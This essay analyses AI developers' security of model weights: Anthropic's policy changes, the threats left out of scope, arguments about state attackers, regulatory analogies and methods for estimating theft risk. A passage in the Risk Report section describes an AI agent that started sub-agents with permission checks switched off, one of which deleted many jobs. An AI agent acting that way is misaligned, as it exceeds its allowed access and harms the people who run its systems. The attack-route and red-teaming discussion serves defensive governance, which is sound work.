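The company may have noticed that the rule was badly drafted only when it was about to apply it, so the timing does not prove that the company weakened the rule to avoid failing it. But a board asked to relax a standard days before it takes effect should ask whether the company meets the existing standard and, if not, what meeting it would require.

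Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, its directors approved the wider exclusion. The policy does not include a record of the vote, so an outsider cannot tell whether the directors discussed it at length or whether the Trust objected. Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

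Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic meets the standard that remained. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate spies, which would include any working for Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies run Anthropic's models in their own data centres, so they can physically access the machines. The policy requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard on a partner's premises too.

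One Anthropic employee answered that this threat was out of scope, and that the May amendment made this clear. Another's personal impression was that the company was highly protected against everyone in scope, including a partner's employees with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. This person added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident. Neither reply makes clear how far the exclusion reaches beyond Anthropic's own staff. A director would need to know, because Anthropic does not employ the people who run a cloud provider's data centres and cannot vet them as it vets its own employees.

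### From a promise to a recommendation

Until 2026, Anthropic promised to have the required protections in place whatever its competitors did, except that a footnote in version 2.2 allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger the world already faced. If it lowered its requirements, it would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

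Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, restructured the policy to separate what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer stopped to build protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

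The argument is stronger against holding back a product than against protecting weights. If several companies already sell similar models, releasing another may change little. But if only the leading company has a model that capable, a state cannot steal one from a weaker company, so theft from the leader can add substantially to the risk even when every other developer is careless.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers,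 but it does not promise SL4.

The other threshold is automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic recommends that developers at this stage have a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make even groups backed by leading states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes logging of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, external review, and research projects on unusually strong security. It broadly expects to lead the industry, but gives no guarantee about how safe AI this advanced would be.

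The two sets of measures also differ greatly on insiders. Anthropic recommends that, once research is automated, even a malicious employee with the highest access should be unable to get significant help in causing a catastrophe. That would require controls on the company's most privileged engineers and its chief executive. Anthropic's own plan relies mainly on AI systems that search the logs for worrying behaviour, which may detect a theft only after the thief has the file.

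The recommended level of security would depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, since those inside it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. A working international agreement could therefore lower that level, but a board would have to be confident that the member states were complying.

The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model at the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach it. Anthropic must then delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at that threshold has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither requirement applies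 in a close race against developers with weak protections, which is the situation the policy was written for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

| | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | ASL-3 covers criminals, terrorists, activists, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns | Same | The company will keep ASL-3 protections or better, without guaranteeing the result |
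| Insiders | ASL-3 covers most, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | ASL-3 covers only those who have no access to systems that process weights and are not compromised by a state | The company plans to log critical work and search the logs for worrying behaviour |
| Protection against states | Required for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development | Same | Recommended to the industry at two thresholds, at roughly SL4 |
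| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and the Trust before going ahead | Same | The same two executives, who tell the board and the Trust after approving a Risk Report; in some cases both bodies must approve it |
| If protection falls short | Equivalent interim measures, or deletion of the weights; no training of equally capable models in the meantime | Same | Disclosure in Risk Reports; a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations |

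### When the board has to approve

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers its models pose, the protections in place and its reasons for going ahead. Staff draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether its assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. After approving it, they "promptly" share their decision with the board and the Trust.

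This gives directors less warning than the 2025 policy did. Under that policy, the two executives shared a decision to deploy a model with the board and the Trust before moving forward. Risk Reports are published on their own schedule and may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between two reports, the next report reviews that decision afterwards. Directors may hear about the model earlier, but the Risk Report procedure does not ensure it.

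Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for an argument that its own models add relatively little to the risks other developers' models pose anyway. The company must also explain how its abilities and protections compare with its competitors', what the world gains if it continues, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

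Whether the directors get a vote therefore depends on how the executives justify their decision. If the executives report that a state could steal the model but that the resulting risk is low, the report goes through without a vote. If they call the risk high and say that competitors create it anyway, both bodies must approve. The rule gives directors a say over that argument, the most uncomfortable one, but it also gives executives a reason to prefer a low rating.

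None of the ratings so far would have required a vote. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk low or very low in all four categories it covered. It concluded that its work benefited society on balance, because staying in business let it do other useful things. In August it raised two of the four ratings, but neither went above low.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to intervene by demanding an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) notes that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report and thinks it should ask for one next time.

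Without such a request, external review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed that threshold. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it down enough to keep overall progress level.

METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests advanced AI models, has already reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It published its opinion of both the text it first received and an updated version. But that section is about what the models can do, so the review cannot replace an inspection of how well the company protects their weights.

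Day to day, Anthropic relies heavily on its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives reports of possible violations. Employees can report anonymously and can report to another executive instead. A report about the officer must go to at least one director. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, and hears promptly about any that prove true and involve a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

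The same policy shows how security can interfere with oversight. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see the complete Risk Report. Now at least 200 employees see all of it, and the rest see a version with a few details removed. The change reduces the number of people who could leak the company's most sensitive information, but also the number who could notice errors in a report to the board.

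The board keeps the power to approve changes to the policy and only has to consult the Trust. So when the directors approved the rules, they decided what kinds of threat the company could accept, while executives decide whether particular models fit within those rules. That is a normal division of labour, provided the directors understood how much the rules allow.

### What the August 2026 Risk Report leaves out of scope

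Anthropic's 186-page August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the security of model weights in an appendix. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company's protections are designed to defend against criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders, as well as states that combine previously unknown software flaws into new attacks. It says that no leading AI developer, including itself, can currently stop such attackers.

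In 2025, Anthropic left out targeted state attacks because the attackers would supposedly gain little from the model. Now it also says that it could not stop them. A board can check the first reason by testing the model, and should expect it to stop holding as models improve. The second could hold for years, however dangerous the models become.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, and gives three causes:

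- It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some of which have better security than others.
- AI is improving faster than defences are, and determined attackers benefit from it.
- Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make the legitimate routes to a model more expensive, so theft becomes more attractive by comparison.

The last of these means that a board cannot consider each protection separately. If it approves measures that stop rivals from copying a model through its answers, it should expect some of those rivals, or the governments behind them, to try harder to steal the weights.

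The appendix lists ten controls. For example, two people must approve access to weights, staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the network limits how much data can leave. RAND places hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4, so Anthropic may be ahead of its overall rating in places. But the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The redactions sensibly hide weaknesses from attackers, but they also mean that only the few people with the full report, including the directors, can judge whether the controls work.

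The report also shows that Anthropic still accepts some risk from distillation. It counts an attack as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to meaningfully improve high-risk abilities such as hacking. To prevent this, Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning and has a smaller model rewrite some of the text the main model produces between steps of a task. In Anthropic's tests, these measures clearly reduced what a copier gained in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. In July 2026 the full set of measures protected only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic called it "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it.

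Some of the gaps concern insiders, including AI systems that work inside the company. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is stresses that Anthropic learned of the agents from the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the incident, but monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

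Nobody stole anything in that case, but a thief, unlike a careless agent, would avoid doing visible damage. When a company excludes employees with high access from its security standard, monitoring is one of the few remaining ways to catch any who steal, and here the monitoring had a gap where it was needed.

The ratings in the report cover misaligned models, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. They do not directly measure the threat from states. Offensive hacking has no rating of its own, though according to ai.rud.is it is the strongest influence on the whole document. A government that stole a model and used it to break into its neighbours' power grids would cause serious harm that fits none of the four categories. A director who reads that every risk is low therefore can't infer that the risk from state theft is low.

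Anthropic also had an unreleased model to protect. The August report describes "Model 2", which is reserved for internal use and somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. By its own account, then, the company had a model that was better than anything it sold and particularly good at the work a rival state would most like to automate, and the protections around it were not designed to stop such a state.

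### Two dates in the roadmap

Alongside the policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic says it is plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. The target date for its main security goal is 1 July 2027.

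Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at two points, one of which is automated research. If the dates for automated research and the planned improvements both prove right, the company will have a system that can automate research for several months before it finishes those improvements. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by the time research is automated, but the examples it gives do not include these improvements.

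Early 2027 is only a possibility, and Anthropic hopes to meet its targets on time or sooner. But meeting the goal would not prove that Anthropic had reached SL4, because the goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. That could make the company much harder to steal from and still leave gaps that a state could use. A director would want to see which items the company expects to leave unfinished, because an attacker needs only one gap.

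The roadmap also records that in May, Anthropic postponed a research project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could work on the broader improvements. Anthropic was sceptical that it could move its work onto isolated networks, which are central to SL5, within the one or two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October, it had built a prototype and was measuring how much the restrictions would slow its staff. It had put less effort into the physical security such a network would need. It planned to soon move some of the servers that run its models into isolated environments, and had begun introducing other controls from the project.

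Fixing common weaknesses first is a reasonable choice, since an isolated network is of little use if someone can walk out with the data. But it leaves the company exposed to the most capable states for longer. Another goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. This should help protect against insiders sooner than the July goal.

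### Other developers

Anthropic's exclusions are easy to quote because it published them, but they do not show that its security is worse than its competitors'. The reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI at about the same level. If Anthropic is right that no leading developer can stop the most capable attackers, then Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have accepted the same threat, whether or not their boards discussed it. However, Anthropic is judging its rivals without being able to see inside their systems.

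OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly in who can refuse. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, while Anthropic's Trust can withhold approval of a Risk Report only when the company relies heavily on marginal risk.

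## Is it a good reason that no developer can stop a top state?

Anthropic's statement that no leading developer can stop the most capable attackers belongs to a longer argument for going ahead anyway. Its policy texts contain most of the pieces, and any leading developer could use it. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. No developer can stop the operations that the most capable states put first, and none could learn to without government help.
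2. If one developer stopped work until it could, its rivals would carry on, and some of them are less careful.
3. A state could then steal a similar model from a rival, so the pause would prevent little harm. The developer that paused would also lose its safety research and its influence on the industry.
4. The marginal risk of continuing, meaning the risk this developer adds to what the world would face anyway, is therefore small or even negative.
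5. A board may accept a risk when refusing it would leave the public no safer.

Most of the factual claims here are at least partly true. But they justify much less than developers have accepted so far.

### Impossible, or only expensive?

No developer could reach SL5 today. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published a proposal by people who helped create RAND's scale. They estimate that if American security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI systems from rival states, the country would be years away from being able to do so. No existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top state's priority operation. They think nobody is likely to build one without government support. The Cipher Brief cites experts who believe that today's commercial security products cannot defend any internet-connected system against a state.

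But OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly no higher than SL3, at least one level below SL4, which RAND designed to stop the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies. A company that cannot stop those agencies' few top-priority operations still has good reason to stop the rest.

As a defender of acceptance might argue, a state may save its best operation for the world's best AI model. SL4 would still make the state use one of its few top operations and neglect some other target, and it would help keep out states that cannot mount such an operation. RAND's experts disagreed about how well the higher levels would work, so a board can't be sure how much protection SL4 would provide, which is a reason to test the measures rather than call them impossible.

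In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and states with new kinds of attack "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This also sounds more like a shortage of money, staff and time than a fundamental limit. Some protections are beyond anyone's present ability, and others the company has not yet paid for or finished, so directors should ask for a separate list of each.

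Whether a developer can stop a top state also depends on when it started preparing. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart, from the SL5 task force, warned that developers were not on track even to have the option of SL5. If a company puts off the preparations and later argues that stopping a top state is impossible, it will be partly responsible for that.

### The choice not to build

Even if no company can protect a particular model, that doesn't mean a company must have it. A laboratory that can't contain a dangerous virus would not normally get permission to grow it, even if it argued that perfect containment is impossible.

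Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, makes a similar comparison in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. He thinks that companies working towards the most advanced AI resemble private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories more than drug companies, and that they will fail if asked to defend themselves against a determined state. Because a company cannot defend itself alone, it should not be free to create the hazard on its own terms.

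A board has options short of abandoning a model for good. It can delay a training run until better protection is ready, keep fewer copies of the weights, or delete them if tests reveal an ability that makes the model unsafe for the company to keep. IFP wants the government to build small secure facilities that could take in such a model in an emergency. For now, a board with such a model has to choose between deleting it and guarding it with the company's existing security.

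### Would the others carry on?

Developers would probably underinvest in security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes them as likely to see security as a costly constraint, and as less willing to pay for it when they believe their competitors are not paying. Former employees of leading developers have described a lax approach to security, driven by the wish not to slow down. IFP expects a company that invests heavily in security on its own to fall behind.

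But this argument treats the decision as a choice between stopping development altogether and continuing as before. A company could instead spend a good deal more on security, accept a delay of weeks or months, and still keep its place in the industry. A developer a year ahead of its rivals can accept a longer delay than one a month ahead, so the argument is weakest for the leading developer, whose model is most worth stealing.

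If competition is all that stops a company from protecting its models better, the company should want a rule that binds every developer. When executives make this argument, the board should ask what the company's lobbyists are saying about compulsory security standards. Support for such standards is good evidence that the executives are sincere, while opposition suggests that competition is only part of the reason.

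### How marginal risk can mislead

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that five developers have equally capable models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its model to a state in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a state steals at least one is about 67%. If one developer deleted its model, the chance would fall to 59%. That developer can therefore truthfully tell its board that keeping the model adds only 8 percentage points to the risk.

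The other four developers can make the same argument. The five shares add up to 41 points, so 26 of the 67 points are not attributed to any developer. Yet if all five improved their security enough to cut the chance to 5% each, the overall risk would fall to about 23%. Every board could honestly report a small marginal risk while the industry as a whole missed most of the risk reduction available to it.

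Anthropic's Risk Reports partly guard against this mistake. Besides the marginal risk, they assess what the company calls the absolute risk, which is the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. In the example, the absolute risk is the 67%. A board that sees only the marginal figure should ask for the absolute one too.

The example also assumes that the five models are equally good. If one developer has a model that nobody can match, its marginal risk is the full 20 points. A company that tells investors it has the best model in the world can hardly tell its directors that a spy could steal an equally good one from a competitor.

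The claim that continuing makes the world safer is harder to test. Anthropic's February report describes how its own progress may speed up less careful developers. They can distill its models, learn from leaks, infer its methods from its products, and raise money more easily once Anthropic has shown there is a market. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic says it "isn't obvious" whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall. A board should not accept a claim that continuing lowers overall risk when the company itself is unsure.

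### When everyone does the same

Anthropic's point that its rivals also fall short is useful information about the industry, but American courts have long refused to treat common industry practice as a complete excuse.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the forecasts that other tugs heeded by taking shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but in 1932 a federal appeals court in New York still held the owners responsible. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is often a fair measure of reasonable care, but he reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new and available equipment, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

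Hand's reasoning depends on the precaution being "available". A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and SL5 is neither, so the reasoning gives little support to someone who blames a developer for lacking SL5 today. It applies much better to protections that a developer could buy or build now and has not, such as hardware limits on outgoing data or closer supervision of people with access. The case concerned tug owners' duty to the people whose property they towed, so it does not settle when directors are personally liable. It does show why a board should not end its discussion just because no other developer has adopted a protection.

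The industry's common practice is unclear. Mitch and colleagues compared several developers' published security frameworks and found that they relied on different standards, controls and thresholds for adding protection.

### People who were never asked

The argument is based on total harm with and without the developer, but it leaves out who is harmed and who benefits. A stolen model could hurt hospital patients, bank customers or people in another country, most of whom have no share in the company and no say in its decisions.

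Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. IFP's example is a foreign power that hides a way into an American AI system for use in a future war. This does not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. Mitch and colleagues found the same problem behind the American security rules for chemical plants, where an attack could hurt far more people outside the fence than inside. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such a site.

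Nobody can get individual consent from 89 million neighbours, let alone from everyone a stolen AI model might harm. Societies let companies impose risks on strangers under laws and licences, which stand in for individual agreement, though imperfectly, because foreigners have no vote on them. But the United States has no licence for training a model that a foreign state could steal, so for now a developer's board makes this decision for people who have not agreed to it, even indirectly. The board can at least tell the government what the company has built and which attackers the company could not stop. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could know more about unreleased American models than American officials do.

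### Speed, theft and the lead over China

Like Harjas, others use the companies' own argument for staying ahead of China to criticize them. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accuses them of treating security as an afterthought and practically handing their most important secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. The Cipher Brief, which put the American lead at seven to ten months, also argues that this lead depends on preventing theft. If a company saves three months by putting off security work and then has its model stolen, it has mainly helped its rival catch up.

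Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that China appears to be in a different race from American companies, which want the most capable systems at any cost and hope for AI that can improve itself. If that's right, an American delay might help China less than the argument's supporters assume. Lohn still expects China to want stolen weights and know-how, to help its own industry and to weaken American markets and influence.

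Defenders of acceptance can reasonably reply that rivals already have much of what they would steal, so stealing a slightly better model would gain them little. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, argued in June that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distill locks in gains for China. In August, CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) described Kimi K3 as the leader of a group of Chinese models that are cheap, good at coding and free to download, with few safeguards.

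This reply fails for unreleased models, which outsiders cannot distill. It works better for models already on sale, but even there it understates what a thief gains from having the weights. Anthropic removes some material from its training data to make its models less dangerous, and thinks it plausible that a sophisticated thief could effectively undo this by training the stolen model further. The reply also fits badly with the argument about staying ahead. If theft would add little because China has nearly caught up, then haste protects only a small lead, whereas a large lead would give a thief a lot to gain.

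Strict isolation could also slow safety research, which is a more serious problem. Outside researchers study Anthropic's released models for signs of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic estimates that this work takes the effort of dozens of full-time people, and counts it among its safeguards. The researchers could not do it if the model existed only on a network with no outside connection. Vetting might also exclude good researchers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and that investigators might be unable to complete background checks on many of the people such a project would want.

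A board can reasonably conclude from this difficulty that it should isolate only the few models that need isolation and let outsiders test a less dangerous version. The difficulty is a weaker reason to leave every model at SL3, because people can query a well-guarded model without being able to copy it.

### How nuclear law divides the job

A company that did everything it could would still face some threat from top states. American nuclear law has divided responsibility for a similar threat between companies and the government for more than half a century.

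The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors and sets their security requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the NRC bases these requirements on its own assessment of each kind of weakness and of what an attack could do. Operators must defend against a defined opponent, the "design basis threat", which is broadly a well-trained, armed group that may have help from an insider and may also carry out cyberattacks.

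The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13), a rule from 1967, limits this duty. Licence applicants need not provide "design features or other measures" specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". A parallel rule, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007), extends the exemption to newer kinds of application, such as approval of a standard reactor design.

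This exemption is a weak precedent for AI developers because it comes with duties for both the company and the state. The regulator decides which threats the company must be able to defend against, and a company that can't do so can't run a reactor. The armed forces and intelligence services take responsibility for the rest. An AI developer that leaves states out of its own security standard exempts itself. No regulator has set the threats it must defend against, and no public body has clearly taken responsibility for the threats it leaves out.

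The comparison is also imperfect. Fear of retaliation protects every nuclear plant, because a country that bombs a reactor starts a war, but a country that copies a file may never face consequences, because the victim may never notice. To defend a developer against theft, the government would have to help inside the company's networks and buildings. It can also be hard to distinguish a company's opponents from the nation's enemies. The attackers of 11 September 2001, for example, were neither ordinary criminals nor a foreign army, and Congress has argued over how strict the NRC should be, especially since those attacks.

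### What happened in other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records and payment cards, for lessons that could apply to AI. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few currently worked for AI developers. They found that a regime needs an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for those who fall short. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps.

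The electricity industry was once in roughly the position AI is in now. For years, an industry body ran voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow. The body asked for legal powers, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

Compulsory rules can also weaken over time. Between 2010 and 2023, the staff investigating breaches of health privacy shrank by 30% while complaints rose. The government went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its authority to enforce the rules lapsed in 2023. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to certify companies missed known weaknesses.

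The researchers then sketched four ways to govern AI security:

| Approach | Who would have to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by a government agency | Every developer of high-risk models | High, with goals for protection against states | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that choose to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
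| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are informed judgements. The researchers could not say which regimes had worked best, because too little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies became. They leave the choice to policymakers and say it depends on how dangerous AI is. Strict government standards may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, and a lighter approach may be enough if the danger is smaller. By that reasoning, a developer that warns of catastrophe has already made much of the case for the first row.

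Strict rules do burden developers. Large companies can absorb them more easily than small ones, and foreign competitors may not face them at all. Mitch and colleagues would therefore scale the requirements to a developer's risk and its ability to comply.

### Proposals for government help

IFP proposes a two-to-three-year national effort, led from the White House, to make SL5 possible. It aims to have the tools ready without requiring companies to use them all immediately. Government agencies would share technology that makes hardware harder to tamper with, pay for research on safer software, and help screen staff. Teams from the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA can imitate a state more closely than ordinary security firms can, so they would attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the login details of real insiders.

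The largest item is a secure data centre. IFP would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories.

Arnold would reserve the strictest treatment for the riskiest models, with government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and secrecy laws covering the models and the methods used to build them. He calls the spending a co-investment by the government. The Cipher Brief favours a lighter arrangement, in which a lead agency gives developers classified warnings about attackers, tailored security services and regular guidance.

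Each plan makes taxpayers cover part of the cost of private companies' ambitions. That may be justified, since a theft would harm the public, but it strengthens the case for giving the public a say in which models the companies build. Government help also doesn't guarantee security. The NSA lost a huge number of secrets to one of its own contractors, Edward Snowden, in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer afterwards, told AI Frontiers that it had to recognise that trusted insiders could be threats. Under her guidance, it began to treat every individual as a security risk.

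Neuberger wants the government to compel AI developers to do more. According to Mehta, Brianna Rosen thinks developers also need classified threat assessments and specialist expertise from the government. The two positions are compatible, because developers may need help to stop a top state and still be doing far less than they could on their own.

The developers have asked for rules too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It also proposes pacing the most advanced work through joint action by companies and government measures that change their incentives, which is the obvious remedy if no company can slow down alone.

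Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) goes into more detail. It accepts that a model that is safe to release is not safe if someone can steal it. It proposes a law requiring large developers to run a security programme that withstands both outsiders and insiders, test their own defences regularly, and report the types of weakness they find to a government agency. It also supports trials in which agencies run or join the tests. The programme would have to be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but the proposal sets no security level and does not specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop, a question the nuclear rules settle first.

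## How can a board estimate a threat it cannot measure?

To match its security to the danger, a board needs some idea of how likely a theft of model weights is and how much harm it would do. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from records of past fires, but a board has no such record of weight thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on advanced AI, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025.

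Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on publicly known attacks would therefore be too low.

### Following the thief's route

One way to estimate the chance of an unrecorded event is to divide it into steps that people have seen before. Aguirre, Brass Gershovich and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks this way, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, to divide each attack into steps. They then estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do.

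A developer can do the same for the theft of its own weights. Suppose a state has three ways to steal them in a given year. The numbers are invented, and each percentage after the first assumes that the earlier steps worked.

| Route | Steps | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Hack an employee's account | Take over the account (80%), reach the systems that hold the weights (20%), copy the weights before anyone intervenes (25%) | 4% |
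| Recruit an insider | Find an employee with access who will cooperate (10%), get the file out (40%) | 4% |
| Go through a cloud provider | Get physical access to the machines (5%), extract the weights (40%) | 2% |

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 10%. A developer that closed the first route completely would still face about a 6% chance of theft, because better defences against hacking don't prevent theft through spies or cloud providers. The true figure would probably be higher, since a thief who finds one route closed can put more effort into the others.

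A board can use RAND's catalogue of 38 attack methods to check that its analysis hasn't missed a route. RAND's experts also scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, but a board can't turn those scores into its own percentages. The scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protections, and a method counts as successful if it helps the thief make progress, even if the thief never reaches the weights.

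A state can also try more than once. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, defines each security level as a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the type of attacker that level is meant to stop. A company that met this standard against a state would still have about a 40% chance of losing its model weights over ten independent attempts.

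A board can use similar arithmetic to estimate the threat from insiders. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees who know a leading American developer's main secrets are leaking them to a rival state, which is roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 200 people has a 63% chance of including at least one leaker, and a group of 20 has a chance of about 10%. This supports the experts who told RAND that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights. But a wartime weapons project is a rough guide to a software company, and a state would concentrate its recruiting on whoever still had access.

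### What a staged attack can show

A company can test some of these steps with a red team, a group that attacks the company at its own request. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. At SL4, it adds repeated manual and automated attempts to extract the weights.

When a red team's attack succeeds, directors learn which route worked and how long the security team took to notice. They learn less from a failed attack. If ten independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show by testing alone that the chance was below 5%, the company would need 59 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers no better than the red team.

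Red teams are therefore more useful for correcting the estimates for individual steps than for producing an overall figure. If a team that starts with an ordinary employee's account reaches the weight systems in three of five tries, the 20% in the table is too low.

### Asking experts

No red team can realistically test whether a foreign service could recruit one of the company's engineers. The board has to rely on judgement for steps like this, and a structured method makes it harder for the most senior or confident person to decide the answer.

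One such method is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert studies the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible figures and a best estimate. The experts then see one another's answers without names, discuss why they differ, and privately revise their own. The organiser averages the final answers. IAPS, a think tank, used the protocol with six professional forecasters and five policy experts to predict whether the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI.

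The choice of experts matters. RAND found that even some senior security specialists had not heard of certain tools that states use, or assumed those tools were infeasible. A panel drawn only from the company's own security team could have the same gap in knowledge. Expert judgement is also least reliable for the attackers that concern the board most. RAND's experts disagreed about the higher security levels, and they agreed less about spies, suppliers and physical break-ins than about hacking.

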